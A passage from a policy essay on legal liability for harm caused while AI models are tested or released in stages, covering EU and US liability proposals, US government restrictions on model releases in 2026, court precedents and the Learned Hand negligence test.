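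These rules apply once a company supplies a product for use, even for free, so they can cover a public beta test. They generally don't cover a model that has never left the laboratory. Anyone harmed by such a model would usually have to prove that the developer or tester was careless, which is difficult for an outsider who can't see how the test worked.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made such claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the recent incidents have revived the argument over liability, including for harm during testing. In October, lawmakers disagreed over whether to bring liability rules back. "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," one Green member told Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability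 rules*.

The EU's AI Act provides for *regulatory sandboxes*, in which companies develop and test AI under a regulator's supervision for a limited time. A company that follows the agreed plan, and the regulator's guidance in good faith, won't be fined for breaking the Act, but it remains liable for any damage its experiment does to other people. This approach is sensible because the company can tell the regulator about a problem without risking a fine, and victims can still claim compensation from it.

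In the United States, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and put government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The draft had one Republican backer and was not law in early December, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months. A liability rule like this would help someone in the maintainer's position if an attack succeeded. Lawmakers would still need to decide how much a developer could recover from a tester that had left the internet connected.

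### When the government chooses the customers

In June 2026 the US government began directly influencing who could use the most powerful models. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Officials feared that criminals or hostile states would use such models to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic disputed the order but took both models offline for everyone days after releasing them, presumably because it had no reliable way to check every user's nationality.

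Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities and they wanted to be sure of the safeguards. President Trump had signed an order on 2 June for a voluntary system in which agencies could examine new models for up to 30 days before release, but the agencies hadn't built it yet.

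OpenAI complied but objected to this kind of process as a "long-term default". It said the model hadn't crossed OpenAI's threshold for critical cyber risk, because in tests on two web browsers it found the beginnings of an attack but didn't produce a working one. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told ABC News that hardly anyone in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the action against Anthropic. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones.

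Other critics objected to the procedure. Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who called it a "backdoor licensing regime". Without published criteria or a way to appeal, the government could favour some companies over others, and a company that lost access to the market would have little recourse.

The restrictions didn't last in their original form. Mythos 5 returned for some US organisations once the government approved it, and by October Anthropic was describing Fable 5 as a general-release model. OpenAI had expected to release GPT-5.6 widely within weeks, and by September ordinary ChatGPT subscribers were using a newer model, Astra. It is hard to tell whether the intervention prevented any attacks, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

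In American courts, government approval protects a company from legal responsibility only in some circumstances. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the Supreme Court largely blocked state-law claims over the safety of medical devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. A year later, in Wyeth v. Levine, it let a musician who had lost her arm keep the damages she had won over a drug's warning label, even though the FDA had approved the label.

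OpenAI would have a weak case for the stronger protection. The FDA's strictest review follows rules that Congress wrote and examines detailed evidence about a device, whereas in June OpenAI shared customers' names and the government gave feedback. Approving a hospital's access to the model also doesn't show that the model is safe for the hospital's patients.

Victims can't easily turn to the government instead, because US law generally protects officials' policy judgments from lawsuits. The Supreme Court allowed a narrow exception in Berkovitz v. United States (1988), which let a family pursue a claim that officials had licensed a polio vaccine without first getting the required test data. When approval is informal and has no required steps, victims have almost no violation to sue over. Such approval can leave the public with less accountability than a formal licence would, while the company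 tells people the government was involved.

Officials are morally responsible for what they decide, including for harm that results from saying no. If a defender couldn't use Fable to find a flaw during the weeks it was offline, and an attacker found the flaw first, the government would share the blame. The developer would still answer for how it built the model and what it told officials about the risks.

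### Does staging show due care?

Lawyers for a developer might argue that a staged release proves it was careful. The American judge Learned Hand gave a simple test for carelessness in 1947. A person is careless if they skip a precaution when

*B* < *P* × *L*

*B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose a $1 million pilot would cut the chance of a $50 million accident from 10% to 4%. The pilot would prevent an expected loss of $3 million, so skipping it would be careless. If it would cut the chance only to 9%, it would prevent an expected loss of $0.5 million, and skipping it would be reasonable.

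A pilot is good evidence of care only if it could have revealed the harm in question. If a heating firm's controllers fail in January, a three-month pilot in mild weather would be a poor defence. The developer also has to act on what it learns. Before OpenAI released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly off. In court, a record like that could hurt a developer more than having no testers, because it is evidence that the company was warned. This gives companies an incentive to test less or record less, so the law should also penalise companies that avoid finding out about possible harms.

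Following common practice isn't enough either. In the T.J. Hooper case (1932), two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Hand held the owners responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The same reasoning applies to AISI's internet access, which was also common practice.

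### Do early users carry everyone else's risk?

The charge that developers pass risk to early users is partly right, but staging leaves those users no worse off than a full launch would. In the rollout to 10,000 people, each early user has a 1 in 200 chance of harm, and the other 990,000 users are spared because the company stops the rollout in time. A full launch would have exposed all one million people to that same chance, including the 10,000 early users.

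If the company chooses trial users at random from all its users for each release, each user's chance of harm before the selection is 1 in 20,000 (1% × 1/200). If it always starts with the same group, such as people on the free plan, that group bears nearly all the risk. Volunteers can agree to the risk, but they may differ from ordinary users, which would make the trial less informative. A company could get most of the benefits of both consent and a representative trial by inviting a broad range of people, telling them what it is testing and letting them leave.

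The developer could also pay for the damage. If each of the 50 people loses $2,000, full compensation costs $100,000, or 10 cents for each of the million users. A developer that won't pay that much is choosing to pass risk to early users. The EU's revised directive prevents companies from using their terms of use to escape liability under it, but customers with purely financial losses still depend on their contracts or on national law.

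Money is a much poorer remedy for death or serious injury, so stages that risk either need stronger evidence beforehand, as drug trials do. Bystanders, such as a software maintainer or a heating customer's neighbour, can't accept a discount, read the terms or leave the pilot, so the developer has to keep the trial from affecting them and pay in full for any harm if it does.
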